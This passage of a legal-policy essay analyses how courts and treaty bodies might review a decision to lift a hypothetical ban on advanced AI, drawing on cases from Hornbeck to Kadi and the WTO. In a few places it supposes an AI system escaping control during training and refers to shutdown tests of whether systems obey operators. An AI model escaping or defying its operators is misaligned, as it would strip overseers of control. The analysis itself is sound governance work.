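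### Two moratoria that judges blocked

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers and causing a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended new deepwater drilling for six months and halted work at 33 wells that already had permits. Companies that supply and service the rigs sued. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June, about two weeks after the first company sued.

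Feldman found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The department's report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium began at 500 feet. The report also implied that outside experts supported the moratorium, but eight of them publicly said they did not. He counted cancelled contracts, lost jobs and the possible loss of rigs to other countries as harms of the moratorium.

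The judge did not estimate how likely a second blowout was or how much damage it would do, although the first well was still leaking. He reasoned that an invalid order could not justify so much economic damage, so he largely decided the balance of harms based on his view of the merits. *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (Center for Progressive Reform, 2010) criticised him for ignoring the grave threat to the public.

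Feldman's ruling had little practical effect. The appeals court refused on 8 July to reinstate the moratorium, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar*, but four days later the department issued a second one, which it lifted in October. The following February, Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, but the appeals court overturned that finding in 2012.

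The Energy Department also imposed a pause on 26 January 2024, when it stopped deciding applications to export liquefied natural gas to most countries while it updated its economic and environmental studies. Louisiana and 15 other states sued. On 1 July, Judge James Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana suspended the whole pause in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2024). The law required the department to approve exports unless it found them contrary to the public interest, and the department had updated its studies before without stopping approvals. Financial losses normally don't count as irreparable harm, but Cain counted the states' lost revenue because they could not recover damages from the federal government.

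His order did not approve any exports. Axios' *Biden's LNG limbo ... is now in limbo* (2024) warned not to expect new permits yet, since the department still had to decide each application. The Trump administration later reversed the pause, and the parties agreed on 1 April 2025 to dismiss the case as moot, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Louisiana v. Biden*. No court gave a final judgment on whether the pause was lawful.

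Both judges accepted financial losses as irreparable, and a barred developer could prove such losses within days, while the safety group would be trying to prove that an unprecedented disaster was likely. American interim relief therefore favours people who want a ban lifted, at least if an agency created it. A ban that Congress enacts is much harder to suspend. The drilling and gas laws also required officials to encourage production, whereas an AI ban would start from a prohibition.

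### What happens after a challenger wins

If the court finds the certification unlawful, its normal remedy is to cancel it (vacatur), which would restore the ban. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who have not sued, but it left open whether judges can still cancel an agency's decision for everyone. Cancelling a certification for the resident alone would not protect her, because everybody else would still be free to build the system.

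Courts sometimes return a decision to the agency without cancelling it. *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment*, in the Yale Law Journal, traces this practice to the 1970s, when some judges worried that a minor mistake could wreck an important set of rules. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which a uranium processor challenged the commission's annual fees. The judges considered how serious the commission's mistake was, including how much doubt it raised about the result, and how much disruption cancelling the fees would cause. They left the fees in force because the commission might be able to justify them, and because it would otherwise have to refund money it could not collect again.

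The D.C. Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court in Washington, called this remedy "the exception rather than the rule". Some judges doubt that the APA permits it, because the act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful decisions. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, has discussed this question.

A developer could use both parts of the *Allied-Signal* test. It would argue that the AI commission could easily add a few pages on the shutdown test and reach the same result. If the ban had already ended, it would also point to the staff it had hired and the customers who relied on its new system. This argument grows stronger the longer an unlawful decision to lift the ban has been in effect. In a 1991 ruling on the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, published by Justia, the D.C. Circuit told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain again its reasoning about an emergency exercise,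 but let the reactor keep its operating licences in the meantime.

An agency whose decision remains in force also has little reason to hurry. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit left some telephone-charge rules in place while the Federal Communications Commission looked for a legal basis for them. Six years later the court had to order the commission to provide one. If judges leave an unlawful AI certification in force, they should at least set a date for it to lapse.

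*Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) shows how vacatur works when people have already acted on a decision to lift restrictions. In June 2005 an agency of the Agriculture Department lifted its restrictions on Roundup Ready alfalfa, a crop genetically modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, without completing a full environmental study. Two seed farms and several environmental groups sued about eight months later but did not ask for a preliminary injunction. Justice Alito wrote that more than 3,000 farmers planted about 220,000 acres before the trial judge ruled against the agency in 2007.

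The judge cancelled the agency's decision and separately prohibited almost all new planting, but he let farmers keep the alfalfa they had already planted. He also barred the agency from even partly lifting the restrictions until it had finished its study. On 21 June 2010 the Supreme Court reversed both prohibitions by seven votes to one. Justice Alito reasoned that cancelling the decision was a less drastic remedy and that the agency might be able to permit some planting safely.

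Monsanto won the case but could not yet sell its seed. *US court lifts limits on GMO alfalfa* (Gillam) quotes the Court's observation that "virtually no" Roundup Ready alfalfa could be grown or sold before a new decision. The agency finished its study and removed the restrictions again in January 2011. Vacatur had restored the restrictions for almost four years, but it had not removed the 220,000 acres already planted. An AI developer could use a two-year gap to train a system and distribute copies that no court could recover.

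### How likely must a mistake be?

The four-part test does not tell a judge how much weight to give each factor. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that judges should minimise the irreparable loss they expect to cause by deciding too early. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a contract dispute over surgical staplers. For an AI ban, the rule is to keep the ban on during review if

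*p × H > (1 − p) × D*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision to lift the ban was wrong, *H* is the harm from lifting it wrongly during the review period, and *D* is the harm from delaying a sound lift for that period. The expected harm is *pH* if the ban ends during the review and *(1 − p)D* if the lift is suspended. The two are equal when *p = D / (H + D)*.

If *H* is 50 and *D* is 1, the break-even *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. If one certification in twenty is wrong, the left side is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the right side is 0.95, so the ban should stay. If the likely result were a containable accident, and *H* were therefore only 2, the break-even *p* would be 33%. If *H* were 1,000, it would be 0.1%.

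The effect of a long case depends on when the harm would happen. The table gives the break-even *p* for three assumptions, counting each year of delay as a loss of 1. The ban should remain in force if *p* is above the figure in the table.

| Length of case | A harm of 50 soon after the lift | Harm of 50 a year | Harm of 50 a year, starting after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5% | 2% | No need for a stay |
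| 1 year | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| 2 years | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 years | 9% | 2% | 2% |

If lifting the ban would create danger at once, suspending the decision to lift it becomes harder to justify the longer the case lasts, because the harm from delay keeps growing. If nobody could finish a dangerous system for nine months, a court that ruled within six would not need to suspend the decision. But the court would have to trust the developer's timetable, and the developer might be able to finish sooner if it had secretly improved its methods during the ban.

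American judges would not apply a 2% threshold under the ordinary tests. In *Nken*, Roberts wrote that a "better than negligible" chance of success is not enough. Posner described his formula as a summary of the usual factors, not a new legal standard, and Judge Swygert, in dissent, objected to reducing them to mathematics. Posner's probability was the claimant's chance of winning in court, which can differ from the chance that the lift was wrong. A claimant could win because the commission's report was poor even though the system is safe, or lose because the report was lawful even though the system is dangerous. Drafters who want a small chance of disaster to be enough to keep the ban in force would have to write that into the statute.

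*H* is contested because it combines a forecast with a moral judgement. Suppose a sound lift would prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million yearly deaths, so a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. If a wrong lift had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people within the year, the expected loss would be 8 million lives and the break-even *p* would be about 7%. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives and the break-even *p* would be about 88%. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could push the threshold almost to zero, so anyone with a plausible argument could stop any lift.

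A judge ruling on an urgent application, perhaps within a week, is in a poor position to choose between these numbers. Legislators could instead make the choice for all cases by providing for automatic suspension for a limited time.

### Systems that suspend decisions automatically

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or court action against an official decision normally suspends it. This can apply even when someone challenges a permit issued to someone else. If a German safety group could challenge the certification in court, the ban would stay in force without the group having to prove that harm was likely. But German courts generally hear only claimants whose own legal rights may be affected, and a plainly inadmissible claim does not suspend the decision.

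The rule that a challenge suspends a decision has large exceptions. Challenges to taxes and urgent police orders do not suspend them, and the legislature has exempted other decisions, such as building permits challenged by neighbours. An authority can also order its decision to take immediate effect if it explains in writing why the public interest or a party's overriding interest requires this. The claimant can then ask the court to restore the suspension. In 2009 the German authorities banned the cultivation of a genetically modified Monsanto maize with immediate effect, and two courts refused to suspend the ban while the company challenged it.

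Similarly, under the EU's main chemicals regulation, an appeal to the European Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal suspends the agency's decision. Many of these decisions order a company to test a substance, often on animals, so it makes sense to settle the dispute before the company does the test. But the rule covers only certain decisions, such as those on registration and testing. The European Commission decides whether to restrict a dangerous chemical, and a challenge to its decision goes to the EU courts, where filing a case does not suspend the decision. Judges there can order a suspension, but in 1999 they refused one to Pfizer, so the ban on its feed antibiotic stayed in force throughout the case, which the company lost in 2002.

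Automatic suspension would not help a developer whose application the commission had refused, because the developer would have no permission to preserve. But if the ban itself were an official's order, a developer could suspend it by challenging it. An AI statute should therefore make clear that a challenge suspends only a decision to lift the ban.

### Could litigants prolong the ban indefinitely?

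Automatic suspension rewards people for suing, whether or not they have a good case. American drug law shows the danger. Since 1984, a company that sues over a patent soon after learning of a generic competitor can usually delay final approval of the competing drug for up to 30 months. Some companies listed additional patents and sued again. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2002 that successive stays had delayed generic versions of the antidepressant Paxil for more than five years. The next year Congress generally limited companies to one such stay for each generic application. A rival firm that profits from an AI ban would have the same motive to challenge a decision to lift it.

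Filing deadlines would prevent some of this. If every challenge were due within 45 days of the certification, a court could hear them all together before the ban ended on day 90, or at least know how many there were. The rival could not wait for the safety group to lose and then file its own challenge. But a filing deadline doesn't limit how long a case takes, or prevent a second round of challenges if the court cancels the certification and the commission issues another. The statute could make suspension automatic only the first time, and require later challengers to persuade a judge to order it.

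A deadline for judgment limits the length of the case more directly. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about American federal contracts, must decide within 100 days, and a prompt complaint normally suspends the contract unless the agency finds an urgent reason to proceed. In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX to build a lunar lander, and its competitor Blue Origin complained. NASA stopped work until the office rejected the complaint at the end of July, within the deadline. Blue Origin then went to court, where the deadline did not apply, and NASA agreed to pause again until the company lost in November.

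German law limits how long repeated appeals can prolong a suspension. After a claimant loses in the first court, the automatic suspension generally ends three months after the deadline for setting out the grounds of an appeal, unless the higher court extends it. A time limit for AI cases would also need a rule for when a court misses it. The developer could gain by dragging out the case if the ban then ended automatically, and the rival could gain the same way if the suspension continued. The better rule would end the suspension unless the judges extended it for a fixed period and gave reasons.

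Lifting the ban in stages would make delay less harmful. The commission might first allow training in a few inspected data centres, then limited use, then general release, and a challenge would suspend only the next stage. American regulators did something similar with genetically modified sugar beets. In August 2010 a judge cancelled the beets' deregulation but refused to add an injunction against planting, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2010) reported. Six months later the Agriculture Department allowed farmers to grow the crop under restrictions while it completed its study.

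Staging works less well if training is itself dangerous, since a system might escape before release. It also creates more decisions to challenge, and three stages, each suspended for six months, could add a year and a half. The commission should therefore use staging only where it can reverse the earlier stage.

A reasonable statute would suspend a decision to lift the ban for six months after the first timely challenge. The court could extend the suspension only if it found a serious flaw in the certification and a credible way for that flaw to lead to irreversible harm, though it would not have to find that a catastrophe was likely. A developer challenging a refusal to lift the ban should also get judgment within six months, because the ban stays in force throughout its case and the commission would otherwise benefit from every delay.

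## Disputes between states, and their effect in national courts

A national court can keep the ban in force in its own country, but the foreign state in the hypothetical may not trust that country's judges and may have no standing before them. The foreign state can instead complain that the country has broken the AI treaty. No international court has automatic power over a state, so whether anyone can rule on that complaint depends on what both states have agreed to.

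### Consent, and what follows it

States consent to jurisdiction in three main ways. After a dispute arises, two states can agree to send it to a court. A treaty can contain a clause that sends disputes about it to a court or panel. Or a state can accept in advance the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, over most legal disputes with other states that have done the same. More than 70 states have made such declarations, many with exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s and the People's Republic of China has never made one, so an AI treaty between them would need its own clause on disputes.

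The ICJ cannot hear a case against a state without that state's consent. In September 2025 Mali applied to the court, accusing Algeria of destroying a Malian military drone, but Algeria had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. According to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), no proceedings will take place unless Algeria does so.

A state suing under a treaty clause usually has to negotiate first. In a 2020 case about closed airspace, the ICJ required a genuine attempt to negotiate but let the claimant go ahead once talks reached deadlock. The WTO normally requires 60 days of consultations. The claimant then files with a court or asks for a panel, and both sides exchange written arguments. A ruling often takes two to four years.

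The ruling binds the losing state, but no police force enforces it. If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the winner can go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. In the WTO, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods if the loser does not comply within a reasonable time. Members of an AI treaty might cut off the supply of advanced chips to a state that does not comply.

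A foreign state has one large advantage over a resident, because it may be able to complain of a breach without having suffered harm itself. The ICJ held in a 2012 case about torture, and again in a 2022 case about genocide, that any member of a treaty can do so if the treaty protects an interest all its members share. A treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably protect such an interest.

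The ICJ can also order a state to refrain from an action while a case is pending, if the claimant's right is at least plausible. In September 2025 it refused, by 13 votes to 2, to stop France from selling a building in Paris that it had confiscated in criminal proceedings. Equatorial Guinea wanted the building back, but the treaty it cited only obliged France to "give priority consideration" to returning property. An AI treaty that only required members to consider each other's objections before lifting the ban would be just as weak a basis for an interim order. Governments sometimes defy these orders. In 1973 the court told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand, and France resumed testing in the Pacific within weeks.

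### Japan's research permits

*Whaling in the Antarctic* is the closest the ICJ has come to a dispute over an exception to a ban. The members of the International Whaling Commission had set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, but Article VIII of the whaling convention lets each member issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan started using such permits in the Antarctic in 1987, around the time it gave up commercial whaling under the deal that led to the American whaling case. Its second research programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued Japan in 2010.

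Both countries had made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction. Japan relied on an exception in Australia's declaration for disputes connected with maritime boundaries. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because the two countries had no boundary dispute in the Antarctic Ocean.

According to the ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a press release on the judgment, the judges held that the purpose of a permit "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They avoided defining scientific research and accepted that JARPA II broadly was research. They asked instead whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to its stated research objectives". Several things counted against Japan:

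- It had not studied whether methods that spare the whales would work.
- It had started JARPA II before the whaling commission's scientists finished reviewing the previous programme.
- It gave little justification for its sample sizes, and it caught far fewer whales than it said the research needed. It took no humpbacks at all.
- The programme had no end date, and after about 3,600 minke whales Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers.

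The court held by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside the exception, so the hunt had broken the moratorium. It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under JARPA II.

Judges could apply the same test to a treaty that let each member license otherwise prohibited training runs for safety research. They could ask why the project needed a system of that size, whether anyone had tried a smaller one, and what the researchers had published. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A government that had licensed its leading developer to train ever larger systems in the name of research would struggle to answer these questions.

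The majority wrote that the evidence "does not establish" that the programme was reasonable, which in practice made Japan justify its use of the exception. Judges Owada and Abraham, two of the four dissenters, thought Australia, as the claimant, should have had to prove the programme unreasonable. The majority's approach suits an AI ban better, since only the government that licensed a training run is likely to have the records.

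Japan obeyed the order and cancelled the next Antarctic hunt, but then made sure that nobody could bring a similar case. In October 2015 it amended its declaration to exclude disputes about research on marine life or its conservation and exploitation, and within two months it sent ships back under a new programme to take 333 minke whales a year. In December 2018 it announced that it was leaving the whaling commission. Its exit took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japanese ships began commercial whaling in the country's own waters the next day. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic, but leaving the commission also freed it from the moratorium. Norway and Iceland were not bound by the moratorium when the court ruled, because they had objected to it (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*).

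A government that lost a case about AI could do the same. This would be harder if the treaty itself contained the jurisdiction clause and forbade members to add exceptions, because a government would then have to leave the treaty to escape the court. The notice period for leaving should be longer than a training run. Otherwise, a member could announce its withdrawal, train the system while claiming only to be preparing, and be free to use it when the notice expired.

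### A moratorium that nobody declared

Governments can also keep a ban in place by never deciding to end it, and a WTO panel ruled on a similar practice in *EC – Biotech Products* (2006). European law had a procedure for approving genetically modified crops and foods, which included a scientific assessment of each. Approvals stopped in the late 1990s, although no official had suspended the procedure. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003, and the panel reported three years after it was established, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*.

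The European Communities, as the EU was then known in the WTO, "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed. But the panel found that one had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the US trade representative's office. Five member states had announced in 1999 that they would try to block approvals until the EU adopted stricter rules, and ministers and European commissioners had spoken openly of a moratorium. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the panel called the moratorium general because it affected every pending application, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it.

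The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires members to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The panel found that Europe had broken that rule, but it rejected most of the complainants' other claims about the moratorium. One was that Europe had no risk assessment to support it. The panel answered that the moratorium was a decision about the timing of approvals, not a health measure, and so did not need its own scientific basis. Europe therefore lost because it had not decided, even though it might have been entitled to refuse some of the products. Europe defended the delay by saying that the science was still developing and that it was drafting better laws. The panel thought that an authority in doubt could refuse an application, attach conditions or impose a provisional ban, but could not postpone its decision indefinitely.

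The panel made no recommendation on the general moratorium because Europe had approved a product in the meantime. The *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from the Oakland Institute, a think tank critical of the biotechnology industry, adds that a moratorium could still be lawful in some circumstances.

The agreement covers risks such as pests, disease and contaminated food, so it would not govern an AI ban. But the drafters of an AI treaty could copy its rule on delay. The barred developer's government could then complain about a council that had left an application without a vote for four years. The government would have to prove that the council was delaying on purpose or taking longer than it needed. As evidence, the government could use officials' statements and the absence of any decisions, as in the biotech case. American law gives a developer less help against such delay,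 because a court will order a decision only if a statute creates a specific duty to make one.

### Who decides that a condition has been met?

*US – Continued Suspension* (2008) was a dispute over whether the condition for ending a measure had been met. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body had found that Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones lacked a proper risk assessment. Europe kept the ban, so in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to suspend trade concessions on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on a smaller amount. Both countries imposed duties of 100%. Under WTO rules, such retaliation must end once the losing party removes the breach.

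In 2003 Europe adopted a revised ban, permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others. It said it had now done the science and that the duties must end. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept collecting them. Neither side asked a WTO panel to check the revised ban. Instead, Europe challenged the duties, arguing that the two countries had no right to judge its compliance themselves.

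The Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals, held that the duties had to end only once Europe had removed its breach in substance, and that passing a new law was not enough. The duties could stay until a panel decided whether Europe had done so. Neither side could decide that alone, and both were obliged to take the dispute to a compliance panel. Europe could start that case itself, but it would first have to describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrected the faults found in 1998. The United States and Canada would then have to rebut that explanation and prove any further breach they alleged.

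If an AI treaty followed this ruling, a government that wanted to end the ban would have to explain how its laboratories had met each condition, rather than just announce that they had. The ban would continue until a panel agreed. The panel would ask members who wanted to keep the ban to answer the explanation, so they could not simply say they were unconvinced. But these members would be in no hurry to start the case, so the treaty should let the government that wants the ban ended start it.

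The Appellate Body also held that a panel should ask whether a risk assessment is supported by "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether it is correct, and that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. (Japan accepted much the same test in the whaling case.) The first panel had gone too far by forming its own view of the hormones. The Appellate Body also considered it unfair that the panel had consulted two experts who had helped to produce the international assessments Europe was disputing. A panel hearing a dispute over an AI ban would have similar difficulty finding independent experts, because many of the people who understand the commission's shutdown test may have helped to design it.

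Because of these mistakes, the Appellate Body could not determine whether Europe had complied. Europe and the United States settled in 2009, agreeing to phase out the extra duties in return for a larger European quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the hormone ban stayed in place. Governments can compromise on trade in this way, but it is hard to see how they would compromise on whether an AI system will obey its operators.

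| Case | What the claimant had to prove | What the other side had to show | Equivalent in an AI dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* | Japan was killing whales that the moratorium protected | In practice, that the programme was reasonable for its research objectives | A government justifies a research exception it has granted |
| *EC – Biotech Products* | A moratorium existed and held up approvals | Good reasons for the delay | A council explains why it has not decided |
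| *US – Continued Suspension* | In a compliance case brought by Europe, how its new measure cured the old faults | Why the explanation fails, and any new breach | A government explains how each condition for lifting the ban is met |

### Appeals from a council of states to a court

An AI treaty might let a council of its members rule on disputes first, as MIRI's draft would, and then allow an appeal to independent judges. Civil aviation already works like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a council of 36 states that can decide disputes about the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under the rules reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the parties to a dispute may not vote on it, and a state that loses has 60 days from learning of the decision to announce an appeal to an arbitration tribunal or the ICJ.

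The ICJ explained its role in these appeals in a case that began when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in June 2017. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four states replied that their real dispute with Qatar went far beyond aviation and that the closures were lawful retaliation for Qatar's other breaches, so an aviation body had no authority to decide it. In June 2018 the council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and they appealed to the ICJ.

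The judges unanimously dismissed the appeal, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). The council keeps jurisdiction over a dispute about aviation rules even if the dispute is part of a larger quarrel, or the accused state may raise a defence from another area of law. A second, almost identical judgment dealt with a related treaty on air transit. If AI treaties followed the same principle, a government accused of lifting the ban unlawfully could not avoid a hearing by arguing that the dispute was really about its rivalry with the complaining state.

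The court said its task was to decide whether the ICAO Council's decision was correct, which is a closer examination than American judges usually give an agency. This was justified because council members represent their governments and are not independent judges. Judge Gevorgian added that they act on their governments' instructions. The court also asked the council to give its reasons in future. The appeal concerned only whether the council could hear the case. Qatar and its neighbours settled their dispute in January 2021, before the council ruled on the closures themselves.

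On 30 June 2025, the council ruled on the merits of a dispute for the first time. It found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought the complaint against Russia in March 2022, according to ASIL.

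Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It denies responsibility and argues that the council used the wrong standard of proof and exceeded its powers in the remedies it ordered. Its main argument is about Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state should not be able to rely on a war it started by aggression, but concedes that this would be hard to apply to the events of 2014. Article 89 extends the same freedom to a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the council. An AI treaty with that wording would be easy to escape, because a government that believed it was losing an AI race could call that an emergency.

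The appeal is still in its written stage. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026, the court's deadline, according to *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to answer. They emphasise that an appeal has a limited scope, while Russia says this one raises complicated questions of fact, so the judges may have to decide how far to re-examine the evidence. In April 2025, Iran brought a separate appeal against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over a council decision in proceedings about the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020.

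An appeal suspends most ICAO Council decisions, including the one on MH17, until the court rules. If an AI treaty had the same rule, an appeal against its council's confirmation of a decision to lift the ban would keep the ban in force, and an appeal against a refusal to confirm would change nothing. But an appeal against a finding that a member was secretly training a prohibited system would suspend that finding, and the member could continue for two years or more. An AI treaty should therefore suspend confirmations automatically on appeal and let findings of cheating take effect at once.

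### Treaty decisions in American courts

An international ruling binds the state, but national law determines whether its own courts will enforce it. In Britain a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. The United States Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but American courts enforce only some of them without a further statute. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the police had not told them they could contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), six Supreme Court justices held that this ruling was not enforceable in American courts, even though the United States had to obey it under international law and President Bush had told state courts to comply. Texas executed José Medellín that August.

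*NRDC v. EPA* (2006) is closer to the AI hypothetical because it concerned a treaty body's decisions on exceptions to a ban. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that its members agreed were critical. Members met each year to set the amounts, and they decided that new production should be allowed only if existing stocks could not meet the need. The Clean Air Act let the EPA grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with" the protocol. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over the 2005 exemptions because it thought the agency had allowed too much new production while large stocks remained.

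The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency. Judge Randolph reasoned that if the members' later decisions were law, an international body could change American law without a vote in Congress, which might be unconstitutional. He concluded that Congress had not meant to allow that. The decisions were political commitments between governments. Other governments could press the United States to honour them, but a private group could not enforce them in court.

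NRDC did establish standing, which a safety group would find more useful than the result. Extra methyl bromide thins the ozone layer and so causes more skin cancer. The industry estimated each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the agency estimated it at about 1 in 129,000. The judges first dismissed the case because the risk was too small. On rehearing, they found that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would probably get cancer because of the rule, and they accepted that as an injury.

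The safety group could try the same calculation. If it had 10,000 members and the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone were 1 in 10,000, it could expect to lose an average of one member a year. But people get skin cancer independently of one another, so a few cases in a large group are almost certain. An AI catastrophe would kill all the members or none, and the chance that none would die in a given year is 99.99%. A judge could therefore accept the cancer figures and still find the group's injury speculative. The same court became stricter in 2007, when it said that claimants who rely on added risk must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

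### Kadi and the limits of obedience in Europe

EU courts are more willing than American ones to give effect to decisions made under treaties. In 1990, for example, the Court of Justice held that people could rely in national courts on sufficiently clear decisions by a council set up under an agreement with Turkey. But the court will not let a treaty body override basic rights, as it showed in two rulings about Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman.

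In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Kadi on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets because UN members were required to. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2008. The judges said that they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN's decision, and that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights. They annulled the freeze for Kadi because he had not been given the evidence or a chance to answer it, and had no effective way to challenge the freeze in court. They left the freeze in force for up to three months to stop him moving his money before the EU could correct its mistakes.

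The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations and listed him again. He sued again and won in the lower court, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013. It held that the authorities must be able to support at least one of their reasons with evidence. If they cannot show the evidence to the person concerned, they can show it to the judges, who then decide how far the secrecy has damaged the defence. No evidence supported any of the reasons against Kadi that were detailed enough to examine. The UN had created an ombudsperson in 2009 to consider requests for removal from its list, partly because of pressure from courts in Europe. It had taken Kadi off the list in October 2012.

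If an AI treaty council named a developer as a danger and the EU then closed that developer's data centres, the developer could use the *Kadi* rulings to challenge the closure. It would have a weaker case against a general ban, which doesn't single out any developer. The rulings would also limit the council's use of secret tests. The council could keep the details from the developer, but EU judges would probably annul the measure if the council kept the details from them too.

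### When the council and a national court disagree

Suppose the treaty council confirms the certification, and the safety group then persuades a court in the country concerned to cancel it because the commission never dealt with the shutdown test. The ban stays in force in that country. After *NRDC v. EPA*, an American judge would not treat the council's confirmation as a reason to end a ban that Congress had enacted, although the commission could cite the council's findings as evidence when it decided again. EU judges would require the EU's own decision to comply with EU law, whatever the council thought. Keeping the ban would not break the treaty, which would allow members to lift the ban but not require them to.

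The court's ruling would protect people less than it seemed to, because once the council had lifted the treaty ban, developers in other countries could build the same systems, subject to their own national laws. Other governments might also complain about the remaining ban. In the biotech case, the panel ruled against six European countries that had kept national bans on products the EU had already approved. It did so because the EU's own scientists had assessed the products and the six countries had no risk assessment that justified a different conclusion. An AI treaty could prevent such complaints by stating that any member may keep a stricter ban.

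The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose the council refuses to confirm, but a national court holds that the commission's certification is valid and that the ban must end. If the treaty requires the council's consent but the statute does not mention it, the developer can start building lawfully under national law. Its government will then be in breach of the treaty, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. American judges try to read an unclear statute as consistent with international law, but they apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with international law.

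| | Council lifts the ban, national court keeps it | Council keeps the ban, national court ends it |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | The ban continues at home | The ban ends at home unless the statute also requires the council's consent |
| In the EU | The ban continues at home if EU law supports it | The ban ends, possibly after a delay set by the judges |
| Under the treaty | No breach if members may be stricter | A breach, which other members can pursue if the treaty provides a court or panel |

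The simplest solution is to write the council's consent into the statute, so that the national ban ends only when the commission has certified and the council has confirmed. Somebody would probably challenge such a clause in the United States, citing Randolph's worry about handing lawmaking to an international body. The government would have a good answer, because since 1813 the Supreme Court has let Congress make a law depend on a later event, and a council that withholds its consent leaves in place a ban that Congress adopted rather than making a new rule for Americans. No court has ruled on that distinction, so the statute should also provide that if a judge strikes down the consent requirement, the ban continues until Congress decides how to replace that requirement.

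The statute could also borrow from the first *Kadi* judgment by delaying for three months the effect of any ruling that ended the ban against the council's wishes. This would give the government time to appeal, ask the council to reconsider or find out what the developer was about to build.

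## How the WTO lost its appeal body

If an AI treaty promises its members an impartial hearing, somebody has to appoint the judges. The WTO's Appellate Body, which ruled on the dispute over hormone-treated beef, has had no members since November 2020 because the United States will not agree to appoint any. A government that loses before a WTO panel can therefore appeal "into the void," as trade lawyers call it, and the ruling against it never takes legal effect.

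### How one member can stop the system

A treaty text, the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, has governed WTO disputes since 1995. It puts a committee of all the members, the Dispute Settlement Body, in charge of them. The committee normally decides by consensus, so any one of the WTO's 166 members can block a decision by being present and formally objecting.

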